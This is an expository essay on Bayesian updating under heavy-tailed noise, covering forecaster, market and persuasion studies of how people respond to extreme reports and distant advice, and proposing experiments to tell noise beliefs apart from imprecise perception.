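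Good and bad quality are equally likely at the outset, so people lose nothing by treating their signals as informative, and everyone does so. If the source is informative, everyone eventually chooses correctly. If it is noise, it may still produce signals strong enough to make someone break with the crowd. When such signals are common enough, people keep switching between the actions forever, and the observer concludes that the source is noise. When they are rare, people may settle on one action by chance, which the observer cannot distinguish from a real consensus.

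For example, suppose informative signals are Gaussian with variance 1 and mean +1 or −1, depending on quality, and noise is Gaussian with mean 0. The observer learns the truth if and only if the noise has a variance above 1. In Huang's simulations, the informative signals had variance 2. The observer's average belief that the source was informative fell to about 0.3 after 60 people when the noise had variance 3, but leveled off at around 0.48 when the noise had variance 1.

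The relevant tails are those of the private log-likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a person's signal favors good quality over bad. The theorem compares the distribution of this ratio under the uninformative and informative sources, so "fatter" is relative, and in the example all the distributions are Gaussian. The theorem also requires signals that can provide arbitrarily strong evidence, which Cauchy signals cannot provide. In the court example, no report with Cauchy noise gives odds above 5.8 to 1. If past actions favored one side by more than that, no one's own signal would change her action, and later actions would reveal nothing about the source.

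When the noise has thinner tails, people with an informative source eventually all take the correct action, but their shared belief never reaches certainty because an uninformative source could have produced the same consensus. If one quality is more likely than the other from the start, an observer never fully learns whether the source is informative, however thick or thin the tails are. People who become sufficiently convinced that the source is uninformative choose the more likely option and stop responding to their signals.

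## How forecasters and markets respond to large surprises

Whether the investor should assume heavy tails depends on how often real reports are badly wrong. Researchers who combine expert judgments nearly always assume Gaussian errors. In *Fat Tails in Human Judgment*, Lobo and Yao (2025) examined 73 data sets containing more than 169,000 estimates and forecasts. They found that large disagreements with the consensus are more common than Gaussian errors would produce, and about equally common across very different groups of people and kinds of question.

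The exponential-power family was fitted to each data set, and most estimates of its exponent b lie between 0.9 and 1.6 (b = 1 is the Laplace distribution and b = 2 is the Gaussian). A Gaussian produces an error of more than five standard deviations about once in 1.7 million judgments. Such an error occurs about once in 45,000 judgments with b = 1.6 and once in 1,200 with b = 1.

These tails are fatter than the Gaussian's, but for b of 1 or more they are not heavy in the strict sense. With a Gaussian prior and unit scales, a report of 100% would move the investor by 22 points if b = 1.6, one point if b = 1 and 0.57 points if b = 0.9. This supports discounting extreme reports, but not dismissing them almost entirely, as the Cauchy investor does. The estimate of b depends mostly on errors of ordinary size, so it is a weak guide to errors of 20 or 50 scale units. Distance from the consensus is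 also not the same as error, because the whole group can be wrong.

### Combining several people's estimates

The best way to combine independent estimates is to average them if b = 2 and to take their median if b = 1. Lobo and Yao recommend a compromise, the average of the mean and the median. The table gives each method's efficiency in large samples, calculated from the standard formulas for the variances and covariance of the mean and median.

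| Distribution of errors | Mean | Median | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (b = 2) | 100% | 64% | 88% |
| b = 1.5 | 91% | 83% | 98% |
| Laplace (b = 1) | 50% | 100% | 80% |

The compromise never does worse than 80% in the table and is nearly optimal in the middle of the range Lobo and Yao found.

In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from 10,189 forecasts by experts on 40 panels, all about quantities whose true values later became known. Cooke measures each error as a percentage of the true value and finds that the average does not stabilize as more forecasts are added, like the average of a sample from a Cauchy distribution.

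Some of the heavy tail comes from measuring errors as percentages of the true value. A modest error becomes an enormous percentage when the true value is close to zero, and the ratio of two independent Gaussian variables centered at zero has a Cauchy distribution. Percentage errors can therefore have power-law tails even if the errors themselves are Gaussian. Cooke repeated the calculation for the panels' average forecasts, excluding true values below 0.1, and the running average still kept growing. But the quantities have different units, so a cut-off of 0.1 means something different for each.

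The practical lesson, to pool experts' distributions instead of averaging their point estimates, is more secure. Cooke's experts also gave ranges, from which one can build a probability distribution for each expert. In 49 panels, averaging the experts' central estimates gave a mean error of about 147,000%. Taking the median of their pooled distributions reduced this to 380% with equal weights and 220% with weights based on the experts' measured performance. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) concludes that nobody should aggregate point estimates at all. The figures don't establish that much, because they compare the pooled distributions with an average, which one extreme estimate can badly distort. The median of the experts' central estimates would have been a fairer comparison.

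### Analysts' forecasts of company sales

The news that forecasters respond to can also be heavy-tailed. In *Expectations Formation with Fat-Tailed Processes*, de Silva, Larsen-Hallock and colleagues (2025) examine about 122,000 observations of sales growth and analysts' forecasts of it, for US and foreign firms between 2000 and 2023. They standardize each firm's growth so that firms with volatile sales don't account for all the extreme values.

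Their test checks whether forecast revisions predict forecast errors. The revision is the change over a year in the analysts' consensus forecast of a firm's growth, and the error is actual growth minus the latest forecast. Analysts already know the revision when they make the latest forecast, so it shouldn't predict the error. If growth tends to exceed the forecast after an upward revision, the analysts revised too little. If it tends to fall short, they revised too much.

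De Silva and colleagues report three facts:

1. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles of revisions, larger revisions go with higher errors, so analysts underreact. In the top and bottom tenths the slope is negative, so they overreact.
2. The probability that standardized growth exceeds x in either direction falls roughly as x^(−2.7) in the tails.
3. Moderately high growth tends to persist in part, while extreme growth tends to revert towards the average.

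The first fact holds for individual analysts as well as for the consensus, and it is as strong among experienced analysts as among inexperienced ones. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar, 2022) had already reported it for most industries in a smaller sample of 63,601 forecasts.

However, mistakes in the database could produce a similar pattern. If the latest recorded forecast is ten points too high, the revision will be ten points too high and the forecast error ten points too low. Rare but very large mistakes like this would create a negative slope among extreme revisions and hardly affect the rest. Similarly, if one year's sales were overstated, measured growth would be too high that year and too low the next, which would resemble the third fact.

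### An ideal forecaster and a linear one

The model that de Silva and colleagues propose splits growth g into a persistent part g* and a one-off shock ε:

g(t) = g*(t) + σε × ε(t)

g*(t+1) = ρ × g*(t) + σu × u(t+1)

The shocks u to the persistent part are Gaussian, while the one-off shocks have a power-law tail. For someone forecasting next year's growth, g* is the state, this year's growth is the signal and the one-off shock is the noise. This is the case of a Gaussian prior and heavy-tailed noise, so the exact result for Gaussian priors applies. If h is the density of growth and σ*² the variance of g*, then

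E[g(t+1) | g(t)] = −ρσ*² × d/dg log h(g)

An ideal forecaster expects moderately high growth to continue in part, but treats an extreme year as a one-off.

De Silva and colleagues then suppose that analysts assume the one-off shocks are Gaussian but otherwise reason correctly. These analysts use the Kalman filter, so their forecasts are linear in growth. The coefficient on growth depends on the variance of the one-off shocks, which a few extreme years make large. The coefficient is therefore too small for ordinary years and too large for extreme ones.

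They estimate ρ at 0.53 and σu at 0.63. The one-off shocks have a standard deviation of 1.33 and follow a t distribution with 2.53 degrees of freedom. The table applies these values to a forecaster who has seen only one year's growth. All figures are standardized growth relative to the firm's average.

| This year's growth | Ideal forecast | Linear forecast | Mixture fitted to analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
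| 1 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.44 |

The last column is needed because the linear rule correctly predicts the direction of analysts' mistakes but exaggerates their size. de Silva and colleagues model analysts' forecast as a weighted average of the linear and ideal forecasts, and estimate the weight on the linear one at 0.29, with a standard error of 0.02. By this estimate, analysts allow for most of the effect of the heavy tails. They still overreact, because their forecast rises by about 0.05 as growth goes from 3 to 10, while the ideal forecast falls by 0.28.

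Analysts have little reason to correct this mistake, since extreme years are rare and most of the variation in growth is unpredictable. Using the linear rule alone raises mean squared error by about 1.2% over the ideal forecast, and using the mixture raises it by 0.1%. A simple change to the Kalman filter, giving less weight to very surprising growth, reproduces the ideal forecast almost perfectly (R² = 0.997, against 0.625 for the ordinary filter). But a forecaster has to estimate how strongly to discount surprises, and with fewer than about 100 past observations, the linear rule works better.

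### A forecasting experiment

In an online experiment, 403 people made 40 rounds of forecasts of a series that de Silva and colleagues generated from a rescaled version of their estimated model. A separate comparison group, of 178 people judging by the number of observations, forecast a Gaussian series. In both groups, a straight line fitted to all the data has a slope of about −0.4, so people overreacted on the whole.

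| Size of revision | Slope, Gaussian series | Slope, heavy-tailed series |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom 40% | −0.42 | −0.49 |
| Middle 20% | −0.39 | 0.97 |
| Top 40% | −0.50 | −0.44 |

With heavy tails, people underreacted to news in the middle fifth and overreacted to the rest. The two middle slopes differ by about 2.4 standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment confirms that heavy tails can make the relationship nonlinear, and its data series carries no risk of database errors. However, participants underreacted only to the middle 20% of news, whereas the analysts underreacted to the middle 80% of revisions.

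Share prices show a related pattern. De Silva and colleagues find that, among smaller companies, moderately good past returns tend to continue, as they would if investors had underreacted, while extreme returns partly reverse. Larsen-Hallock and colleagues suggest that momentum investors, who buy recent winners and sell recent losers, should leave out the stocks with the most extreme returns.

### Bond prices after employment reports

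In the analysts' case, the extreme number is usually accurate but unlikely to last. The model of uncertain precision implies that traders who doubt the number itself should also respond less than proportionally to large surprises. Hautsch and colleagues tested this using Treasury bond futures prices in two-minute intervals around 161 releases of the US employment report between 1991 and 2005. The surprise is the reported number of jobs minus the median forecast, as a percentage. Bond prices rise when there are fewer jobs than expected.

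Hautsch and colleagues also needed to measure how much traders should trust each report, apart from how surprising it was. The government revises its job figures a month later, and large revisions tend to follow one another, so recent revisions help predict how accurate the next figure will be. The researchers compared this predicted accuracy with the spread of analysts' forecasts, then split the reports at the median into more and less reliable ones.

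The table gives the immediate percentage change in bond prices. The linear model ignores reliability, and the other two columns come from the best-fitting curves. Hautsch and colleagues report the figures in the linear and less-reliable columns for the two negative surprises. The other figures follow from their coefficients.

| Jobs surprise | Linear model | Less reliable reports | More reliable reports |
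|---|---|---|---|
| −0.18% | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| −0.06% | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| +0.06% | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.32 |
| +0.18% | −0.69 | −0.74 | −1.22 |

When a less reliable report shows fewer jobs than expected, tripling the surprise from 0.06% to 0.18% raises the response only from 0.31% to 0.36%. After a more reliable report, the same increase in the surprise more than doubles the response. Traders would respond this way if they took a very large surprise as a sign that the number was unreliable.

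The evidence is weaker when there are more jobs than expected, because tripling the surprise then roughly triples the response even for less reliable reports. The theory implies the same response in both directions, so something else must account for part of the curve. The theory also implies a more pronounced S-shape for reliable reports, but the estimated response to them is nearly linear. Hautsch and colleagues suggest that their sample had no surprises large enough to reveal the bend. That is plausible, because it takes a larger surprise to discredit a source that traders trust more, but it means the data don't test this part of the theory.

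### Trading volume after earnings announcements

Doubt about a report's precision can push investors' estimates further apart. Armstrong and colleagues look for this effect in trading volume, because investors who disagree have a reason to trade with each other. In their model, a graph of volume against the earnings surprise is M-shaped. Volume is low when earnings match expectations, peaks at a moderate surprise in either direction, and falls again for extreme surprises.

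Their sample contains 87,944 quarterly earnings announcements by 4,739 US firms from 1990 to 2019. They measure surprise as the gap between actual and forecast earnings per share, divided by the share price. They then compare trading volume on the day of the announcement and the day after with the firm's normal volume. Volume rises with the size of the surprise for the smallest 95% of surprises, but has no clear relationship with size for the largest 5%. The best-fitting polynomial for volume as a function of surprise is M-shaped.

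The M-shape is more pronounced when earnings are harder to interpret. To measure this difficulty, Armstrong and colleagues take the spread of analysts' forecasts and remove the part that moves with the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility. They treat the remainder as a measure of uncertainty about the precision of the firm's earnings. The response of share prices to earnings is also more S-shaped when this measure is high.

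The evidence that trading volume stops rising is stronger than the evidence that it falls. A smoothed curve, which doesn't impose a particular shape, levels off at the extremes, and only the polynomial curve declines. Armstrong and colleagues also removed the most extreme surprises to limit the effect of outliers. The largest remaining surprises are about 1% of the share price, so the sample excludes the announcements for which the predicted fall should be clearest.

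### Coarse categories

Investors may also respond weakly to the size of a surprise because they pay little attention to it. News reports describe earnings in categories, such as beating the analysts' forecast, as well as in numbers. Graeber, Roth and Sammon (2025), in *Coarse Categories in a Complex World*, propose that people rely more on the category when they find it hard to work out what the number implies for the share price. They then react strongly to whether the company beat the forecast and only weakly to the margin. This produces an S-shaped response to surprises, even if everyone trusts the figures completely.

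Graeber and colleagues study more than 176,000 earnings announcements by over 6,000 companies between 1986 and 2019. They find a pronounced S-shape in how returns respond to earnings surprises. For surprises no larger than 0.2% of the share price, each additional 0.1% goes with a return 1.7 percentage points higher over the next five days. When they include surprises of up to 5% of the share price, the increase is only 0.24 points.

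Graeber and colleagues then compare companies by how uncertain the link is between a company's finances and its share price. When this uncertainty is one standard deviation higher, the response is about 13% stronger in the narrow range and 13% weaker in the wide one. Harder-to-value companies therefore have a curve that is steeper near zero and flatter further out. They argue that existing explanations can't easily account for this crossing of the curves.

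But uncertain precision can produce it too. As before, ρA is the precision of the news before it arrives and ρF that of the prior. The probability density of a surprise of exactly zero is proportional to √ρA, so after very small surprises the fraction of the surprise that investors accept is

E[ρA^(3/2)] / (ρF × E[ρA^(1/2)])

This is greater than E[ρA]/ρF, the fraction they would accept if they knew the precision equaled its average. In the earlier example, where 90% of reports are careful and 10% careless, the two fractions are 0.78 and 0.72. Investors who are unsure of the precision therefore respond more to small surprises and less to large ones. If the precision of earnings is also less certain at hard-to-value companies, the crossing doesn't favor either explanation.

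A jump at zero would be better evidence for categories, because uncertainty about precision implies a smooth curve there. Returns respond steeply but mostly smoothly around zero. Graeber and colleagues suggest that people judge surprises of a familiar size more accurately, and find that the past frequency of different surprises explains about half of the jump between narrowly missing and narrowly beating the forecast. That uncertainty does not explain the other half. Earnings management might, since a company that adjusts its accounts to reach the forecast and still misses by a cent has probably run out of ways to adjust them.

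The spread of analysts' forecasts gives limited help in choosing between the two explanations, because the studies interpret it differently and neither tests its interpretation against the other's. Graeber and colleagues find that returns respond less to surprises when the spread is wide, especially for surprises near zero. They attribute this to a wide spread making it harder to tell whether a company beat or missed expectations. Armstrong and colleagues use a similar spread, after removing the effect of the VIX, to measure uncertainty about the precision of earnings.

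The clearest evidence for categories comes from an experiment in which Graeber and colleagues asked investors to predict how five real companies' share prices would move on the day of an earnings announcement, given a particular result. A randomly chosen half of the investors got a harder version, with irrelevant details added to the news and a 40-second limit for earning a bonus. The harder version made predictions more S-shaped, with larger responses to small surprises and smaller responses to large ones. Neither change gave investors a reason to think the company's figures were less accurate, so doubt about precision is an unlikely cause.

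The category explanation fits the bond market less well. Bond traders responded differently to equally large job surprises depending on the size of past revisions. The size of those revisions affects how reliable the figure is, but not whether it beat the forecast. Both mechanisms could well operate, with difficulty mattering more to individual investors in a hurry and reliability more to professional bond traders.

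Later price movements could help show whether the flat part of the curve is a mistake. For hard-to-value companies, Graeber and colleagues find signs that investors overreact to small earnings surprises and underreact to large ones, though their estimates are imprecise. De Silva and colleagues find the opposite in sales forecasts, where analysts overreact to a year of extreme sales growth. The two results may both be right because they concern different quantities.

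## How people respond to extreme claims and distant advice

Analysts and traders have to wait for extreme news, but a researcher running a persuasion experiment can choose how far a claim lies from what the audience already believes and can attribute the same claim to different sources.

In 1966 the psychologists Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko had participants read an essay on how many hours of sleep people need a night. Most people say about eight. Different versions of the essay recommended eight hours, seven hours and so on down to zero. Bochner and Insko attributed the essay to either John Eccles, a physiologist with a Nobel Prize, or the director of a YMCA. The director's essay changed opinions most when it recommended three hours, and Eccles's when it recommended one.

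Nemecek's *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change* (1985) reviews this experiment and the conflicting results that preceded it. In 1957 Hovland, Harvey and Sherif found that moderately distant messages changed opinions most, while in 1960 Zimbardo found a linear response when the message came from a close friend. Bochner and Insko expected a curve for both of their sources, but the trend for Eccles was linear, without significant curvature. His influence on opinions dropped sharply at zero hours, though the drop was not statistically significant.

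The response to Eccles therefore looks like the Gaussian case, while the response to the YMCA director looks like a heavy-tailed one. If opinion change only levelled off as the advice became more extreme, that would be weak evidence about the noise. Few readers think anyone can live on one hour of sleep, and a prior that rules out distant states limits the shift even under Gaussian noise. A fall in opinion change is stronger evidence, because if the error is log-concave and independent of the state, a more extreme report can never move the estimate back, whatever the prior. So if opinions really do return towards eight hours, readers must either assume errors with heavier tails than the Laplace or suspect that the essay is unrelated to the truth.

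The results make more sense if credibility is the probability that a report is careful than if it is a smaller error scale. Suppose readers' prior for the right amount of sleep has a standard deviation of one hour. Cauchy errors with a scale of about 4.4 hours then put the director's peak at three hours. If Eccles differed only in having a smaller scale, his peak would be closer to eight hours, at about 5.5 for a scale of one hour, but it was further away than the director's. In the earlier example of careful and careless analysts, raising the probability that a report is careful from 90% to 99.9% moves the peak outward, from a report of about 2.5% to one of about 4%.

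### Changing one's mind or disparaging the source

*Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change* (Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith, 1963) instead attributes the curve to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. A reader who disagrees with an essay can't argue with its author, so she can reduce the discomfort only by changing her opinion or by thinking less of the author. The discomfort grows with the distance between the essay and her own view. If the author is perfectly credible, she can only change her opinion, but if the author is moderately credible, thinking less of the author becomes the easier option once the distance is large.

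Participants ranked stanzas of modern poetry and then read an assessment of one of them, credited either to T. S. Eliot or to a student at a teachers' college. According to Nemecek's review, opinion change under the more credible source increased as the discrepancy went from small to moderate, and did not fall significantly after that. Under the less credible source, opinion change rose and then fell.

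A Bayesian who doubts a source's precision behaves in the same way, but for a different reason. On the dissonance account, people disparage the source to relieve discomfort, so they should do it less when they don't care about the question. On the Bayesian account, their doubts depend only on how improbable the report is. Opinion curves can't distinguish the two accounts, and neither can ratings of the source, which fall with distance under both.

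### Weight and shift

Research on advice has measured the response in another way. In experiments that Ilan Yaniv published in 2004, people estimated the dates of historical events, saw somebody else's estimate and then gave a final answer. The weight of the advice is

weight = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Yaniv found that people gave more weight to their own estimates than to advice, and that they gave advice less weight the further it was from their own estimate.

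The shift in a person's estimate is the weight they give the advice multiplied by its distance from their initial estimate, so the shift can grow even as the weight falls. If the weight is 50% at a distance of 10 years, 40% at 20 years and 30% at 40 years, the shifts are 5, 8 and 12 years. The shift keeps growing as long as the weight falls by a smaller factor than the distance rises.

In the earlier example with unit scales, an investor who assumes Laplace errors moves 42% of the way to a report of 2% and 20% of the way to a report of 5%, although her total shift is larger for the 5% report. If she assumes Cauchy errors, she moves 36% and 9% of the way, and her total shift is smaller for the 5% report. Yaniv's finding that people give distant advice less weight therefore counts against Gaussian errors, but it doesn't favor Cauchy errors over Laplace errors. Giving distant advice less weight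 need not be a mistake. If the errors in other people's estimates have the shape that Lobo and Yao found, an ideal receiver with a Gaussian prior would do the same.

A mathematical model from communication research makes the same distinction. Huang, Fink and Cai (2021), in *Psychological Discrepancy in Message-Induced Belief Change*, write a person's final position as a weighted average of the initial position and the message, in which the weight of the message is multiplied by

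e^(−γψ)

Here ψ is how discrepant the message feels, which is proportional to the actual discrepancy divided by the range of positions the person has in mind. If the message and the initial belief would have equal weight without the discount, the message's share of the weight falls from 50% to about 22% as γψ rises from zero to 1.28. The shift in belief still grows over this range and declines only beyond it.

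In an experiment with 448 people, Huang and colleagues varied both the position of the message and the range of positions that people considered. This model fitted better than three others, including one in which people misjudge the position of the message rather than discount its importance. However, the 1983 study that introduced the model estimated γ at 0.015 (standard error 0.004) when people read two messages and only 0.004 (standard error 0.003) when they read one. The single-message estimate is compatible with no discount. Researchers have not settled on the shape of the curve either, and *Mathematical models of message discrepancy* proposes a steady rise instead of the hump that previous models predicted.

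Averages across people create a further difficulty. In the sleep experiment, each reader saw one essay, so the curve joins the averages of different groups. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick showed in 2009 that people who receive advice often keep their own estimate, switch to the adviser's or split the difference. Suppose each person goes halfway towards any advice within her personal limit and ignores everything beyond it. If the limits follow an exponential distribution with mean L, the average shift at distance d is

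½ d e^(−d/L)

This rises smoothly to a peak at d = L and then falls, although no individual has a smooth response.

### Vision and movement

In studies of perception and movement, researchers can control the noise and collect hundreds of responses from each person. Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert used such an experiment in 2004 to measure how much people care about large errors. Participants aimed at a target while the experimenters added random errors with a skewed distribution.

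Suppose 80% of shots land 2 mm to the left of where a person aims and 20% land 8 mm to the right. The average error is zero, so someone who minimizes squared error aims straight at the target. Someone who minimizes absolute error aims 2 mm to the right, so that most shots hit it. Someone who minimizes the error raised to the power 1.7 aims about 0.8 mm to the right. Körding and Wolpert found that people penalized small errors roughly in proportion to their square, but that the penalty grew more slowly for large errors.

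This makes people robust to outliers, but the robustness comes from their loss function, since they could learn the distribution of errors from practice. The same ambiguity affects the advice experiments. Someone who gives distant advice little weight may believe it is probably wrong, or may be choosing an answer that is very likely to be nearly right, at the risk of occasionally being far off.

The psychologist David Knill studied belief more directly in 2007, using two cues to the slant of a surface. One was the small difference between the images in the two eyes, and the other was the shape of a figure. A figure that looks like an ellipse half as tall as it is wide could be a circle tilted by 60 degrees. If the difference between the images suggests a tilt of 35 degrees, either that cue is wrong or the figure is really an ellipse about 0.61 times as tall as it is wide.

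Knill's model assumed that most figures in the world are regular, like circles, and a minority have random shapes. Shape is then a precise cue most of the time and a very poor one otherwise, so its likelihood has a narrow peak and broad tails. As the conflict between the cues grew, the weight people gave to shape fell smoothly but never reached zero, and the model fitted their judgments well. In a companion experiment, Knill surrounded the test figures with randomly shaped ellipses for five days, and people gradually gave shape less weight. The weight they gave it did not change when circles surrounded the same test figures. This is better evidence for a noise model than any single response curve, because changing the errors people encountered changed how they responded.

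### Does opposing evidence backfire?

Bochner and Insko's readers moved less towards extreme claims, but they did not show a backfire effect, which is a shift away from the claim. In an experiment, Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) paid regular Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from politicians and commentators on the other side. Republicans became substantially more conservative. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that change was not statistically significant.

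Chen and Zaman explain this by perceived bias, which a receiver subtracts from what she hears. They suggest that the parties may have differed because Republicans assumed a larger bias in the messages they saw, or because Democrats considered theirs noisier and responded less. They favor the first explanation, citing Republicans' distrust of mainstream media.

Subtracting a source's expected bias produces backfire only if its messages are more moderate than the receiver expected. A conservative who expects liberal accounts to exaggerate has no reason to move in either direction if they exaggerate exactly as much as expected. This explanation therefore holds only if Republicans overestimated how liberal the messages would be. Measuring their expectations before the experiment would have tested this.

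Older experiments that Nemecek reviews provide better evidence that people correct for bias. In 1966 Walster, Aronson and Abrahams told people that arguments about the powers of law enforcement came from either a convicted mobster or a prosecutor. Both were more persuasive when they argued against their own interests. In 1978 Eagly, Wood and Chaiken kept a mayoral candidate's message the same and varied only what the audience would expect the candidate to say. The message was more persuasive when it was unexpected.

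If bias correction fully explained people's responses, only the gap between the actual and the expected message would matter. Nemecek tested essentially this idea on 183 students at a small college, choosing a topic from the rules on compulsory chapel attendance and visiting hours. Nemecek varied both the source and the message to keep that gap nearly constant while changing the message's distance from the students' own opinions, and distance still had a separate effect. This may be because students subtract only part of a source's bias, or because they trust some sources more than others. The questions also asked what policy students would choose, which is partly a matter of preference, so there may be no true state for them to learn.

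Later studies have mostly failed to find backfire. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 politically charged issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that backfired. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found no backlash in three large survey experiments. Chen and Zaman cite a 2020 review by Swire-Thompson and colleagues as documenting the effect, but that review concludes that backfire is not a robust phenomenon. Reading a single correction is very different from receiving a month of partisan messages, so these results don't directly contradict Bail and colleagues, but they do suggest that any theory of persuasion should treat backfire as an exception.

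Chen and Zaman compare their prediction that extreme messages don't backfire with an "affective tipping point" that Redlawsk and colleagues reported in 2010. In that study, voters in a simulated election at first became more attached to a candidate after seeing negative information, and changed their minds only after seeing enough of it. The researchers varied the amount of negative information rather than the extremity of a single message, so the study doesn't test the prediction.

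### Imprecise perception of evidence

These explanations all assume that people can work out how strong a piece of evidence is, given their view of the source. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) assumes instead that people know which way a signal should move them but have only a rough idea of how far. Let S be the strength of a signal, the absolute value of its log-likelihood ratio between two hypotheses. People form a noisy estimate of S, know that it is noisy and adjust it towards the strength of a typical signal. They therefore treat weak signals as stronger than they are (overinference) and strong signals as weaker than they are (underinference).

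If log S varies across signals with variance σS², and the estimate of log S has a Gaussian error with variance σe², the average perceived strength is

k × S^β, with β = σS²/(σS² + σe²)

This is the linear rule for Gaussian noise again, applied to the logarithm of the signal's strength.

In the main experiment, 500 people saw a card from one of two decks and judged which deck it came from. One deck had more spades and the other more diamonds, in proportions that varied from round to round. In a 2023 draft, Augenblick and colleagues estimated β at 0.76 and k at 0.88. With these values, a card that should raise someone's probability for one deck from 50% to 51% would raise it to about 52%, one that should raise it to 80% would raise it to 76%, and one that should raise it to 95% would raise it to 88%. People switch from overinference to underinference when the card should raise the probability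 to about 64%. Earlier experiments of this kind had nearly always found underinference, but none of those in a large survey had used a single signal, such as one card, that was weaker than 60%.

Doubts about the source could explain the underinference in this pattern but not the overinference, because a participant who suspects that some cards are uninformative should discount every card, including the weak ones. Augenblick and colleagues also found the pattern among 500 basketball fans, who overreacted to baskets in the first quarter of a game and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. In the card experiments, it was stronger among people who had less experience with the task and those who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking, which is consistent with people having difficulty judging how strong a signal is.

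Their account could also explain why analysts overreact to extreme years of sales growth, which are weak evidence about the following year.

### An experiment to separate the two

Imprecise perception and heavy-tailed noise can produce almost identical behavior. Suppose the court ruling is equally likely to raise or lower profits by one point, and the errors in reports about it are Gaussian with a standard deviation of one. The table gives the odds in favor of a rise for three people. The first applies Bayes' rule correctly. The second perceives strength according to the formula with β = 0.76 and k = 0.88, extended well beyond the range of the experiment. The third applies Bayes' rule but assumes exponential-power errors with b = 1.76 and a scale of 1.63.

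| Report | Correct Bayesian | Imprecise perception | Bayesian assuming b = 1.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 1.30 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 403 | 31 | 31 |
| 10 | 485 million | 5,300 | 5,300 |

For reports of 3 and above, no realistic experiment could distinguish the second person from the third. Their responses agree because the log-likelihood ratio of a distant report grows as x^(b−1) under exponential-power errors and perceived strength grows as x^β, which is the same power of x when b = 1 + β. The two people differ on weak reports, where the second overinfers and the third underinfers.

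A better experiment would vary the noise. One group could study a source with Gaussian errors and another a source with Cauchy errors, scaled so that ordinary errors look alike. Both groups would then receive reports at many distances. If people flatten their responses because of their beliefs about the source, the groups should come to differ most on extreme reports, and the Gaussian group should move closer to the correct odds. If the cause is imprecise perception, the Gaussian group should still infer too little from extreme reports, however well they have learned the source's past errors.

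In a second test, researchers could tell half of each group how many times more probable the report is under one hypothesis than the other. These participants would not have to judge the report's strength themselves, so those who perceive strength imprecisely should improve. Those who distrust the source should keep discounting its reports, because they don't accept the stated number. Participants could also receive an ordinary report from the same source after an extreme one. If the extreme report made the source look careless, they should give the ordinary one much less weight, whereas imprecise perception alone should not reduce their trust.

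Seeing a few hundred Gaussian errors in the first test can't rule out a blunder that happens once in 10,000 reports, so participants may reasonably keep some of their initial suspicion. The experimenter would need to ask them how likely they think such blunders are.

### Why a fitted curve is not enough

A person's response curve depends on her prior as well as her noise model, so even a perfectly measured curve doesn't reveal the noise model. Someone who always moves halfway towards a report could have a prior and noise that are both Gaussian, both Laplace or both Cauchy. Someone with a Gaussian prior whose shift levels off at a maximum of one point could have σ0 = σε = 1, or σ0 = 2 and σε = 4.

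If her prior is known to be Gaussian, the curve does determine the noise. If h(x) is the shift and m(x) the predictive density, the exact result for Gaussian priors gives

m(x) ∝ exp(−∫ h(x) dx / σ0²)

and removing the Gaussian prior from m leaves the noise density. Researchers therefore need to ask people about their priors before showing them any reports. They also need to know what kind of estimate people are giving. With a Gaussian prior, Cauchy noise and unit scales, a report of 2% gives a posterior mean of 0.72% but a most probable value of 1.00%.

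Nor does a good fit show that people use Bayes' rule. Allahverdyan and Galstyan (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, produce a humped curve from a rule that is not Bayesian. A person first averages her own probability distribution, p, with the other person's, q, and then pulls the result back towards her own:

new opinion ∝ √(p × [εp + (1 − ε)q])

Here ε is the weight she gives her own opinion. If q barely overlaps with p, the result is nearly p, so she hardly responds to very distant opinions.

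Other observations can also distinguish this rule from Bayes' rule. A person who follows it doesn't change her opinion at all when she hears one identical to her own, whereas a Bayesian who receives independent confirmation becomes more confident. The rule also makes the order of messages matter. In an example from Allahverdyan and Galstyan, someone who is undecided between two possibilities hears from one person who is certain of the second possibility, then from another who is certain of the first. With ε at one half, she ends up 53% confident in the first possibility, because the later opinion counts for more. For a Bayesian who trusts both people equally, the two opinions cancel out in either order, unless she thinks the truth may have changed in between.

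Augenblick and colleagues use a test that needs no assumption about the noise. If a person's probability for an event is π, her uncertainty is π(1 − π). Under Bayes' rule with a correct prior, the expected squared change in her probability equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. Suppose she starts at 25%, and news will raise her probability to 50% with probability one third and lower it to 12.5% otherwise. Her expected squared change is 0.03125, and her uncertainty falls by the same amount on average, from 0.1875 to 0.15625. If she overreacts to news, her expected squared change is larger than the expected fall in her uncertainty.

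Prices in betting and options markets fail this test in the way imprecise perception predicts. In about 260,000 sporting events and about 20 years of options on the S&P 500 share index, implied probabilities moved too much when the outcome was far off and daily news revealed little about it. They tended to move too little close to the outcome, when news was more informative. However, prices reflect traders' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs, and the time left is only a rough guide to how informative the news is. The test can show that beliefs move too much or too little, but prices could fail it either because traders wrongly assume heavy-tailed errors or because they misjudge the evidence.
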